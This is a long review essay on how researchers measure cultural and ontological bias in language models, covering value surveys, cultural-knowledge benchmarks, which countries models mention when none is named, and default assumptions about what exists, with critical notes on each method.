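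In their last test, they prompted the models to answer as people from one of 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Using software to tune the prompt on half of the questions cut this ratio to 1.94. These ratios probably overstate the failure, because national averages are close together, and a real citizen who had to choose one answer per question would also be some distance from them.

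Leaving out a neutral option can be enough to produce a finding. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues later offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The forced choices may reveal a weak leaning that the neutral option conceals, or they may be close to arbitrary. Either way, a user who doesn't force a choice would not see the ranking.

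A model's multiple-choice answers can also conflict with what it writes in free text. In an early demonstration, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) tested two now-obsolete models on the 62 statements of a popular online political quiz. The models both picked from the quiz's options and wrote pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model ever switched from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged them to agree.

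Rewording the quiz's opening question moved each model further on the quiz's chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Yet both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the way people use them, varying the wording, and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

### Two attempts at a better test

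Two projects from September 2026 try to fix these problems. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) replaces survey questions with short scenarios that each offer two defensible courses of action, for example one that favours personal autonomy and one that favours obedience. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on the "emancipative" side of one axis or the secular side of another. The researchers wrote 224 scenarios, one for each combination of seven themes, four roles and eight values, so they could check whether a model's score depends on its role.

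A model's survey answers depend heavily on the role it is given. The twenty models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting as a user's agent and 80% when judging somebody else's behaviour. Their ranking was steadier. Didenko and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank identically in all four roles and averages 0.25 if the four rankings are unrelated. W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while a Russian model, T-lite, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. The test can therefore separate models at the extremes but not those in the middle.

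The stable rankings that Didenko and colleagues found could reflect the order of the answer options rather than the models' values. The emancipative or secular option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios that an automatic check could classify, and the researchers kept the order fixed. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language. They report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its sample size and results are missing from their records. They also used a single prompt template and tested no people, so the scores cannot show whether a model is close to any human population.

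*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) handled the order of options better. Its 304 questions concern food, family and leisure, and each has four equally acceptable options drawn from different cultures. Each option appears in every position, so a preference for the first or last position cancels out. Six models were tested with no hint about the user. After an adjustment for how often each culture's options appeared, they chose British or American options about 35% of the time, and Ethiopian and northern Nigerian options 3% each. An even split among the twelve cultures would give each 8.3%, or 17% for the British and American options combined.

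Arora and colleagues then named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice. The models picked the matching option between 50% and 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But they followed the instruction more often for well-documented cultures, and the gap between these and the least documented cultures grew in all six models. Adding a fact about each option to the prompt, without naming a location, barely changed the choices.

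This is a more convincing measurement of a default than most, because the position of an option cannot explain it, but the meaning of the default is less clear. All the questions are in English, so a model that picks a British breakfast may be guessing that an English-speaking user lives in Britain. Arora and colleagues also used the same instructions throughout, so their results don't show how much the answers would change with different instructions. A preference for one breakfast over another is also weak evidence about a model's values.

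### A country is not one culture

Most of these comparisons use a country's average answers to represent its culture. New Zealand's averages mostly reflect its non-Māori majority, so a model could match them exactly and still answer very differently from the people of the Whanganui River. Social scientists disagree about how serious this problem is. Some argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that nations are strong cultural units.

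Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, compared models with individual people instead of with national averages, which let them measure how much of the variation in people's similarity to a model can be predicted from their country. Country predicted from 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding fifteen social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised the range to between 28% and 43%. Even with these included, more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

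Differences in social mix explain little of why some countries' answers are closer to the models' than others. Swedish people's answers were closest on average and Bulgarian people's were furthest away, a gap that could arise if Sweden had more graduates. To check, Wightman and colleagues gave more weight to respondents of types that were scarce in their own country's sample, so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

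How much country matters depends on the questions. The full set included opinions on climate change, gay rights and the European Union, so national differences may partly reflect each country's politics and media. On a narrower set of 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a person resembles someone who values a certain trait, country predicted much less for most of the models. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, and countries elsewhere may be more or less divided internally.

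Another weakness of country averages is that the World Values Survey's value scales may not measure the same thing in every country. Alemán and Woods, whom Wightman and colleagues cite, raised this concern in 2016 and said comparisons are safest among rich post-industrial democracies. Other researchers, including Christian Welzel, one of the cultural map's creators, consider the concern overstated. If Alemán and Woods are right, a model's distance from Jordan's average is harder to interpret than its distance from Finland's, even if researchers question the model carefully.

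### Which findings survive

Noise makes small differences the least reliable. The largest shift from tone that Nguyen and Ahmad observed, 2.4 map units, is twelve times GPT-4o's distance from Finland, so that closeness doesn't justify calling GPT-4o's values Finnish. But if a shift of that size moved GPT-4o straight towards Jordan, a gap of 1.7 units would remain. Large distances can therefore be meaningful despite the noise, but exact coordinates, nearest countries and rankings of similar models are too unstable to rely on.

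The models' lean towards self-expression is the best-supported finding. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place showed it, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the GPT position that Tao and colleagues had reported. Random noise would scatter the models in all directions. A fault common to all the tests could still produce this agreement. The obvious candidates are the use of English and the multiple-choice format, but neither seems sufficient, since Haslett and colleagues found a lean towards American answers in Chinese as well as in English, and Jeripity Venkata found mostly individualist advice in free text.

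The finding that Chinese and American models answer alike still holds, but less strongly, because a noisy test tends to make different models look similar. It is evidence against a large effect of a model's country of origin but doesn't rule out a small one.

It is much less certain whether any of these scores predicts what a model will do. Didenko and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the values they elicited from models and the same models' ratings of matching actions. Didenko and colleagues also cite *STONIC* (2026), in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation (median 0.04) with how the same models completed everyday situations in free text. Testing an assistant's advice directly is therefore a more reliable way to learn what it will tell a Nigerian user about an arranged marriage than inferring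 it from survey scores.

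## Which cultures do models know, and which do they mention unasked?

Cultural bias can also show in answers that express no opinion. If a user asks what to cook for a wedding for a family in Addis Ababa, a good answer requires knowledge of what people there eat. A user might also ask for an example of a coming-of-age ceremony. An example from any country will do, so the answer shows which countries the model defaults to when the question doesn't specify one.

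Researchers test what models know about a culture by asking questions that have a right answer for a named place. They separately test which cultures models mention unasked, using questions that leave the place or culture unspecified.

### What people eat, and how they reserve a seat

Much everyday knowledge never reaches the web, because people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected some of it with questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Local people from 16 countries and regions proposed the questions, and the researchers kept 500 that made sense in all 16. Five people from each place then gave short answers to every question.

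A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the right option is the most common local answer and the wrong options are other countries' answers to the same question, so the model has to distinguish, for example, an Iranian snack from a Greek one.

The models of the time averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English, 69% on Spain in Spanish, 51% on Iran in Persian, 21% on northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date. The scores also combine cultural knowledge with language ability, so a model could do badly on a question about what Ethiopian children eat only because it reads Amharic badly. Models did better on Ethiopia when the questions were in English.

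The two Koreas allow a cleaner comparison because they share a language. GPT-4 scored 31.6 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, and reviewers found that most of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South. Nearly half of its wrong answers about Ethiopia were stereotypes. Its answers about food in West Java showed some knowledge of the region, but they repeatedly gave seblak, one of its most famous dishes, in place of more ordinary foods.

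Some answers marked wrong may be correct in a nearby town. The most popular answer to a question received an average of only 3.2 votes out of five, and the five people sometimes came from the same area.

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to write harder questions. People described customs from their own lives, such as Singaporeans leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it. Software turned each custom into a question with four options, and the same people revised the questions after seeing how a model answered. Five other people from the same place then checked each question. The researchers kept 1,696 questions, covering 45 countries and regions, on which at least four of the five checkers agreed.

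In the easy version, the model picks one of the four options. In the hard version, it is given each option separately, labels it true or false, and scores only if all four labels are correct. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people.

That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that judged each statement correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 61% of the time (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61). But the easy version does have a flaw, because a model can get many answers right by associating China with chopsticks, without knowing anything about when people use them. Chiu and colleagues showed this with a program that ignored the question and used numerical representations of the words to choose the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It scored 40.4%, well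 above the 25% expected from guessing.

Models show the same tendency on questions with several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people eat with (both chopsticks and spoons). On the hard version of the test, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several. People's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points.

In the NormAd benchmark, by Rao and colleagues, the model reads a short story about somebody's behaviour in a named country and has to judge whether it would be acceptable there. INCLUDE, by Romanou and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions from local exams in many languages, so it tests what schools and professional bodies expect people to know. For IndQA, OpenAI had experts write questions in Indian languages on subjects such as food, law and literature. Each expert also listed the points a good answer should contain,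 and a grading model checks the free-text answer against that list. OpenAI kept questions that its own best models had mostly failed, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would fail most questions about India.

The same caution applies to *JUBAKU* (2026), for which Japanese writers composed dialogues designed to bring out social biases particular to Japan, such as those about regional dialects or rank. The model has to identify the unbiased reply. Nine Japanese models averaged 23%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 91%. Since the writers were trying to make models fail, the 23% is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary conversations. The more useful finding is that the same models did better on three bias tests adapted from English, so a translated test can miss the problems that matter most locally.

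Current models would probably score higher on the 2024 benchmarks, but the 2026 tests by Arora and colleagues showed that models still did worse on poorly documented cultures than on well-documented ones.

### When any country would do

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) examines which places models choose when a question names none. The researchers put 1,320 such questions to eight models in 24 languages. The questions cover 66 subjects, from mythology and table manners to labour and land use. A typical question is "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", which leaves the model to supply the region. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed any that hinted at a location.

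Another model, GPT-4o mini, then read every answer and listed up to five countries the answer referred to. The researchers checked 264 answers by hand in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found that GPT-4o mini had identified the right country in 98.5% of them. They did not check Amharic, Assamese or Hausa, where it may be less accurate.

The language of the question had the largest effect. On average, 66% of answers referred to a country where that language is official. The share was 31% for English, 36% for Russian and 48% for Chinese, but 79% for Bengali and 83% for Assamese. In Hausa, 31% of answers gave no identifiable country.

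An earlier paper, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, reported nearly the opposite about older GPT models, which often gave answers from English-speaking cultures to people writing in other languages. The questions differed, so the two results don't prove that models have improved. The newer result also contrasts with the survey evidence from Haslett and colleagues, who found that switching between English and Chinese barely changed models' ratings of moral issues. The prompt's language can apparently change which country a model talks about without much changing the values it expresses.

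Excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, the models mentioned Japan most often. Each language produced 10,560 answers (1,320 questions for eight models). The models mentioned Japan in an average of 577 answers per language, excluding Japanese, and the United States in 414, excluding English. India followed with 197, China with 170 and France with 153. In English, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

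"All LLMs" and "obsessed" are too strong, though. Japan was the most-mentioned foreign country for five of the eight models, tied with the United States for Gemini, and came behind the United States for the other two. The paper's text puts Japan first for six models, but its table of counts does not support this. Leaving out English and Japanese, Japan was mentioned more often than the United States in eleven languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, and less often in eleven others, including Korean, Hindi, Persian and Swahili.

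Japan's overall lead comes largely from languages with a lot of text online. Japan appeared only 43 times in Amharic, because 77% of the answers were about Ethiopia and 11% named no country. The models named an average of 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, they tended to name more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation of 0.84).

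An Amharic speaker therefore gets many answers about Ethiopia, which may be what they want. But the models tested in BLEnD did worst on questions about Ethiopia, so those answers may often be wrong.

The counts are also limited evidence of the models' attitudes, because Fernandez de Landa and colleagues recorded which countries appeared, not what the models wrote about them. Japan might appear because a model treats Japanese customs as normal, or because it treats them as a vivid example of "culture" that would interest an outsider. The researchers tested eight models, mostly small or older versions such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all at default settings.

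### The preference for Japan appears after pretraining

To find out when the concentration begins, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models from four companies with the assistants made from them, using only the English questions. A base model may not respond to a question with an answer, so they put a few sample questions and answers before each one. Two of these samples named a country, and if the model merely repeated one of those countries, they counted the question as unanswered.

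All eight assistants mentioned Japan more often than their base models did. The average rose from 148 mentions to 341. The average for the United States rose much less, from 299 to 343, while India's fell from 146 to 92 and Russia's from 26 to 3. The assistants named more countries in total, but seven of the eight spread their answers less evenly among them.

These raw counts make the change look larger than it is, because base models left an average of 243 questions unanswered and assistants only 13. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. This is good evidence of a shift towards Japan. The paper's claim that post-training also sharply increases references to the United States holds for some models but not on average.

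Its claim that the assistants converge regardless of who built them also needs qualifying. Mentions of China fell in all five models from Meta, Google and Mistral but rose in all three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in one case from 32 to 310.

We can narrow down the timing with the Olmo models, because the Allen Institute also releases versions from partway through post-training, after the model has learned to imitate example answers but before it trains on preferences. The table gives mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the counts of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues.

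| Model | Country | Base model | After example answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Olmo 3 7B | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |

Most of the change happens when models are trained on example answers, and later training reverses it only partly or not at all. The direction varies between models. Olmo 3 7B moved towards Japan and away from the United States, while OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model of the same size from the same institute, moved mainly towards the United States. The direction seems to depend more on the particular training examples than on post-training in general, though the study did not examine the examples.

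An obvious objection is that the base models were shown sample answers and the assistants were not. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues therefore tested three of the Olmo assistants with the base models' prompt. The figures changed, but the assistants still leaned towards Japan and the United States. They did not run this check on the other companies' models. Olmo 3's base model also left 608 of the 1,320 questions unanswered, so its low figure for Japan is based on little more than half of the questions.

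### Choosing between cultures' answers

Researchers can also give a model several culturally distinct options and see which it prefers. Naous, Ryan and colleagues did this in Arabic in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024). They took sentences from posts on X and replaced entities, such as names, foods and drinks, with gaps. For example, a post about going out with friends after evening prayers might have a gap where the drink belongs. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to Arab and Western entities in that gap.

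Three Arab drinks and three Western ones form nine Arab-Western pairs. If a model assigns the Western drink a higher probability in six of those pairs, it scores 67% for Western preference on that sentence. Naous, Ryan and colleagues found that models often failed to adapt to a clearly Arab context.

The method is strong because it changes only the entity in a sentence and never requires the model to state an opinion. However, a word can also be more probable because it is common, so part of the preference may reflect word frequency rather than cultural assumptions about what people drink after prayers. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) is a later benchmark of cultural bias for Asian languages.

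A preference for a drink is weak evidence of values. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) made models choose between ten one-sentence pieces of advice for each of 2,182 dilemmas about matters such as family, work and education. Each piece of advice corresponds to one of ten groups of societies from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the advice from descriptions of each group's values, without naming the group, and human reviewers checked that it was reasonable and distinct. Each group's advice appeared equally often in each of the ten positions.

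All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. Its share averaged 20.2%, twice what chance would give, and ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Germanic answer came next with 12.4%. Models chose the answers for the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) and Eastern Europe (5.6%) least often. The Nordic answer led in all seven subject areas, and the position of an answer among the options had a negligible effect. Models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but the company's country made little difference.

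This result fits the cultural map, on which GPT-4o's nearest neighbour is Finland, although the two come from very different kinds of question. "Western" only partly describes the preference, because Sub-Saharan African answers (11.5%) did slightly better than those for the English-speaking group (11.3%).

The weak point is that o3 wrote the options. A "Nordic" answer is o3's idea of what Nordic values imply, and o3 may write more appealing sentences when it describes consensus and equality. The reviewers checked whether the answers were reasonable, but not whether they were equally appealing. No people took the test, so nobody knows how often Egyptians would pick the answer meant to represent them, or whether they too would prefer the Nordic one. The dilemmas were also all in English.

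Rahman and Salam also asked the models to justify their choices. The models mostly cited group loyalty, achievement and planning for the future. They mentioned gender equality in only 5.7% of their explanations, which is surprisingly low if egalitarian values explain the Nordic lead. The models' stated reasons may not reliably show why they made those choices.

The culture that models favour depends on the task. They tend to use Japan as an example, choose British or American customs from the options that Arora and colleagues offered, and give Nordic answers when asked for advice. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues list mentions of twelve countries, none of them Nordic. Counting the countries mentioned in a model's answers would therefore be a misleading way to judge whose values those answers express.

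### Does this reduce culture to trivia?

Knowledge benchmarks can be criticised for testing facts about a culture, such as its snacks and seat-saving customs, rather than an understanding of it. Someone could memorise every answer in BLEnD and still not understand why a particular remark would offend a family in West Java. Rahman and Salam make a version of this criticism, saying that existing benchmarks test recall rather than decisions between conflicting values. The program that scored 40.4% without reading the questions supports the criticism, at least for multiple-choice tests.

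Defenders can reply that ordinary facts are often what users need. A model that names seblak as the food for every meal in West Java will give bad advice about a wedding there, however well it describes Sundanese values. Some of the questions also test more than recall. A model has to avoid a stereotype to answer that Chinese people use both spoons and chopsticks, and NormAd's stories require it to apply a norm to somebody's behaviour.

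Factual knowledge is also arguably a minimum requirement. If a model doesn't know that a custom exists, it can't take the custom into account unless the user explains it. A low score is therefore informative, unless the language or the scoring caused it, but a high score is much weaker evidence because a model can know a fact without using it. For instance, the facts that Arora and colleagues put in their prompts barely changed the models' choices.

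The objection is more serious for framings, because the way researchers build these tests tends to remove them. Myung and colleagues needed questions that people in all 16 places could answer, so they dropped those that applied to only one country. This makes scores comparable, but it also excludes any question that only one culture would think to ask. For example, "What does the river need from us this year?" makes sense to someone who regards the river as a relative, but it has no short answer in most of the world.

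Chiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting people choose their own subjects. Italians wrote most often about food (14 questions, or 39% of theirs), and Israelis wrote about religion more than most groups did (10 questions, or 24%). Those choices may reflect what each group finds worth mentioning, although the numbers are small. But a model's score measures only whether it answered correctly, not whether it would have raised the same subjects. Requiring four of five people to agree also removes matters on which members of a culture disagree.

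A model that correctly answers every test question about the Whanganui River could still recommend swapping one river for another. To detect this, evaluators have to pose a problem without saying which facts are relevant, then examine how the model reasons.

Chang, Qu and Li ask models for metaphors for abstract concepts in five cultural settings, to find out whether a model draws on different ways of thinking or keeps one dominant framework and changes only the local wording. A model that described time as money in every setting, and only replaced dollars with rupees, would be keeping one framework, even if it could also name local snacks.

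## What do models assume exists when no worldview is specified?

Suppose a town asks a model how to reduce flooding, and the model suggests levees, upstream reservoirs and a warning system. The answer treats the river as a moving body of water but never states that a river is only that. Ontological assumptions, which are assumptions about what exists, are harder to detect than values because they mostly go unstated, while values usually show in what the answer recommends.

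Asking a model directly whether a river is a living being shows which ontologies the model has learned about, but not which one it uses by default, because the question itself raises the possibility that the river is alive.

A model's choices can also differ from the views it endorses. Most of the models in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) scored lower than people on a scale of speciesism, the tendency to rank humans above other animals because of their species. Yet in dilemmas about a sinking boat, all of them favoured humans over dogs and pigs more strongly than adults or children did. They nearly always chose to save one human rather than several animals.

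*The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (Köhler and Neuhaus, 2024) offers a more exact approach. It defines a text as committed to a kind of thing if the text logically entails that such things exist. For example, "The council must pay the river's owners" commits a text to rivers having owners, although ownership isn't its subject. This approach doesn't detect omissions, because an answer that never mentions the river's human kin entails nothing about whether it has any. To notice an omission, a researcher needs some idea of what else the answer could have contained.

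### A tree without roots

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) illustrated such an omission by asking GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. It drew a trunk with a half-circle of branches and no roots. Stanford HAI recounts that Haghighi had imagined a tree with roots, so she tried again and told the model that she was from Iran. GPT-4o added stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. A request in Persian produced no roots either. They appeared only when she began the prompt with "everything in the world is connected".

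Naming Iran changed the style and setting, but the model still drew the tree as a separate object that ended at the ground. Checking whether a model can draw trees from many countries would not reveal this assumption.

The pictures are weak evidence about what models assume in general. Roots are underground, so most pictures of trees leave them out, and the prompt that worked came close to specifying them. Haghighi and colleagues also show only one picture per prompt. The example better illustrates how a model can adapt to a culture's style without changing the underlying concept of the thing it depicts.

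They use "ontological harm" to mean the long-term damage a system does when it limits the ways of being that people can imagine or talk about. Someone checking a therapy chatbot for bias in its values might ask whether it treats all its users fairly. Someone looking for ontological harm would also ask whether it ever raises the possibility that a community, rather than an individual, might need to heal. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a related process, "ontological flattening", in which a system turns a contested meaning into a technical category that then passes as neutral. A planning database that listed the Whanganui River only as a water resource would be an example.

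### What four chatbots said about humans

Haghighi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions, once each. Some questions were about ontology itself, such as "What is an ontology?", and others tested assumptions indirectly, such as "What is a human?" The researchers then examined the answers from four angles, which they call orientations.

| Orientation | What to ask about an answer | What the chatbots did |
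|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Does it allow for more than one account of reality? | All four defined a human as a biological individual |
| Groundedness | Does it describe a particular people's account or a vague type? | GPT-3.5 listed "African ontologies" as a single item |
| Liveliness | Does it treat accounts of reality as changing? | Bard called its own assumptions "fluid and adaptable", but its answers did not reflect this |
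| Enactment | Does it apply the ideas it says it recognises? | After giving several definitions of a human, the chatbots used only the biological individual elsewhere |

Bard and GPT-4 offered separate biological and cultural definitions of a human, but both kinds started from an individual organism. Haghighi and colleagues, who draw on anthropology's "ontological turn", count these as several perspectives on one reality rather than different accounts of what is real. An alternative account could define a person through their relationships with other beings, or include the microbes that live in the human body and may affect how people think. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies.

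The researchers also asked the chatbots what view of reality a person might form after memorising all of a chatbot's training text. None of the chatbots named a non-Western philosophy. When asked for views from outside Western philosophy, Bard named Taoism and the Māori concept of *whakapapa* (genealogical connection). GPT-4 gave Buddhism its own category but grouped all Indigenous ontologies together in another. Copilot misinterpreted the request and gave two non-Western versions of an argument for the existence of God.

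So Bard, at least, could produce some of this knowledge when asked but did not do so by default. Haghighi and colleagues infer that more varied training text may not be enough, because variety already in the text can stay hidden.

They describe their exercise as exploratory, and the chatbots they tested are now old. Asking the same question again might have produced a different answer. They also developed the questions in conversation with GPT-3.5 and did not put them to any people. Many English speakers would probably define a human as a biological individual too, so the answers may reflect ordinary usage rather than anything peculiar to chatbots.

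Software built around a model can also contain assumptions about what exists. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated town in which a language model controls 25 characters. The program chooses which memories to give a character by scoring how recent, relevant and important they are. Its developers expected breakfast to score low on importance and the end of a relationship to score high. Dreams and visions, which matter greatly in many traditions, never enter the memory. Retraining the language model would not change that, because the limit is in the program's design.

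### Metaphors, pairs and points of view

Several newer projects look for default assumptions without asking about them. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for each of five countries and with no country specified, then measured how close in meaning the metaphors were. In six of 20 comparisons, the metaphors with no country specified were significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's. These included the comparisons with China, India and Brazil for metaphors about death. Two comparisons favored the other country, and the remaining 12 showed no clear difference. This is modest evidence of an American default, from one model writing in English.

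When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside it rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy in which the self only seems separate. The model used this one school to represent the whole country.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested models with groups of three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", as Atari and colleagues did with GPT in the hair and shampoo test. American models often grouped the words by relationship, a style of thinking that psychologists associate with East Asia. This differs from the earlier GPT result, so the test doesn't show that models consistently group things in a Western way.

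An answer's point of view can also reveal what it treats as normal. *InsideOut* (2025) defines insider-outsider bias as an unfair tendency to adopt some cultures' perspectives by default. In *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered 376,000 Reddit questions associated with seven countries. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether each answer, including its own, was written from an insider's perspective. It labelled answers from Mistral's Ministral "insider" most often, and the ranking of the models held across the countries and subjects the researchers compared. But perspective can be hard to score, even though it is visible in the wording. Of two people who checked a sample of the "insider" labels, one accepted 75% and the other accepted all of them.

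### The categories in ChatGPT's answers

Köhler and Neuhaus tried to identify the most general categories that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, used by default. They found that asking it to list them was misleading, because it named categories from the philosophical literature rather than the ones it used. So they asked about ordinary things, such as the difference between a monkey and a hammer. ChatGPT answered that a monkey is a living organism and a hammer is an inanimate object. They reused those categories in further questions, varied the wording, and kept the categories that ChatGPT applied consistently.

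In the resulting hierarchy, everything is an entity, and most entities are concrete or abstract. Concrete entities are objects or occurrences. Objects are natural or artificial, and natural objects are living, like birds, or non-living, like stones. ChatGPT also distinguished a person from that person's life, and it did not think a duck and the table it sits on combine to form a third object.

Many English speakers would see this as common sense, but it conflicts with the Whanganui account at a basic level. Rāwiri describes a world with no distinction between animate and inanimate life, while ChatGPT's default categories include that distinction even when no one has mentioned a river.

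Other answers were inconsistent. Asked the same question in two conversations, ChatGPT said a shadow was a concrete entity in one and said it was not in the other. It said national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then said a flag is physical and not abstract. It classified glaciers as objects in one conversation and as occurrences in another.

Köhler and Neuhaus argue that ChatGPT does not store a single ontology. Its answers depend on the prompt, and even a small change in wording can lead it to contradict itself. They therefore think it would be a mistake to look for a prompt that reveals its real ontology. Yet they report a "stable core" of categories across many conversations. Part of that stability comes from their method, since they discarded categories that ChatGPT used inconsistently.

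### Eight models and their beliefs about the world

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two questionnaires to eight much newer models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model answered both questionnaires ten times, with every question in a separate conversation.

The first questionnaire has 18 statements about what the world is like, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". The answers give scores from 0 to 5 for how good, safe, enticing and alive the respondent thinks the world is. On average, the models scored below a sample of 5,171 people on all four scales, with the largest gap for "alive" and the smallest for "enticing". Claude Opus 5, however, was close to the human average on every scale except "alive".

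These scores were unusually stable for a questionnaire given to models. Rewording all 18 statements changed a model's score on a scale by an average of only 0.15 points. The human sample is weaker evidence because it consisted of volunteers, mostly English speakers in the United States. The models' answers were bleaker than this sample's, but they may not be bleaker than those of people in general.

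The "alive" scale also measures something narrower than its name suggests. Its five statements are about purpose and destiny, for example "The universe needs me for something important". A Whanganui elder could reject that statement and still regard the river as a living relative. Two of the five statements refer to "me", so a model may score low because of how it learned to describe itself in post-training.

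The second questionnaire has 42 questions with a total of 119 possible positions, on subjects from free will to the existence of God. On 53 of the positions, all eight models gave the same verdict every time, either always choosing the position or never choosing it. They agreed that:

- biology and environment both shape human nature, which is partly rational and partly irrational;
- people are equal and interdependent;
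- political and economic systems are unjust;
- humanity should live in harmony with nature;
- life is worthwhile.

The models disagreed most about whether morality has a source beyond humanity, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, and whether prayer, ritual or magic can change the world. They also disagreed about whether mechanisms give the best explanations. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models in the test, put a community's interests above an individual's. This may reflect where they were made, but it is one question out of 42.

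The figure of 53 overstates how much the models agree. When they all choose the same answer to a question with three options, it counts as three shared positions, because they also agree in rejecting the other two. Some options are also hard to choose, such as the one that people with different values should "be punished or changed". There are no comparable results for humans, who might agree on many of the same positions.

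The questions also rest on assumptions about what exists. One question is about the proper relationship between humanity and the natural world, and the options are submission, harmony or mastery. All three treat humanity and nature as separate things. Someone who considers people younger relatives of the river could choose harmony as the closest option, but so could a hydrologist who favours sustainable dams, and the results would not distinguish between them.

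### Llama before and after post-training

To find out where the bleaker view comes from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the 18 statements to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained model scored significantly lower on the first three and about the same on the fourth. They suggest that training a model to anticipate harmful requests may teach it to describe the world as more dangerous, but they did not test this.

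The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the base model's resemblance to people may be partly accidental. Random answers would average 2.5 on each scale, which is within one standard deviation of the human average for "safe" (2.88, SD 0.91) and "alive" (3.01, SD 1.15), and only just outside it for "good". A base model that often guessed could therefore seem fairly human, and this one's answers did vary more from one round to the next. Guessing can't explain why the post-trained model scored below the human range. Post-training probably changed the answers, but it is less certain that the base model started with a human-like view.

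*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that post-training changes these defaults. In three small models, safety training reduced spiritual belief and the tendency to attribute minds to animals and natural things. On a scale from 0 to 10, the trained models attributed much less mind to animals than people did (4.04 against 6.25), but almost as much to other natural things (2.26 against 2.36). A model can thus match the average survey respondent on whether nature has a mind and still be far from the Whanganui view.

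### A stable default, or whatever the prompt suggests?

The main evidence for a stable default ontology is that models answer consistently. On average, a model's answers differed between two rounds of the 42-question survey 13% of the time, while two different models' answers differed 22% of the time. Moore, Deshpande and Yang also found models fairly consistent across rewordings and translations in an earlier test of 8,000 questions about values (*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, 2024).

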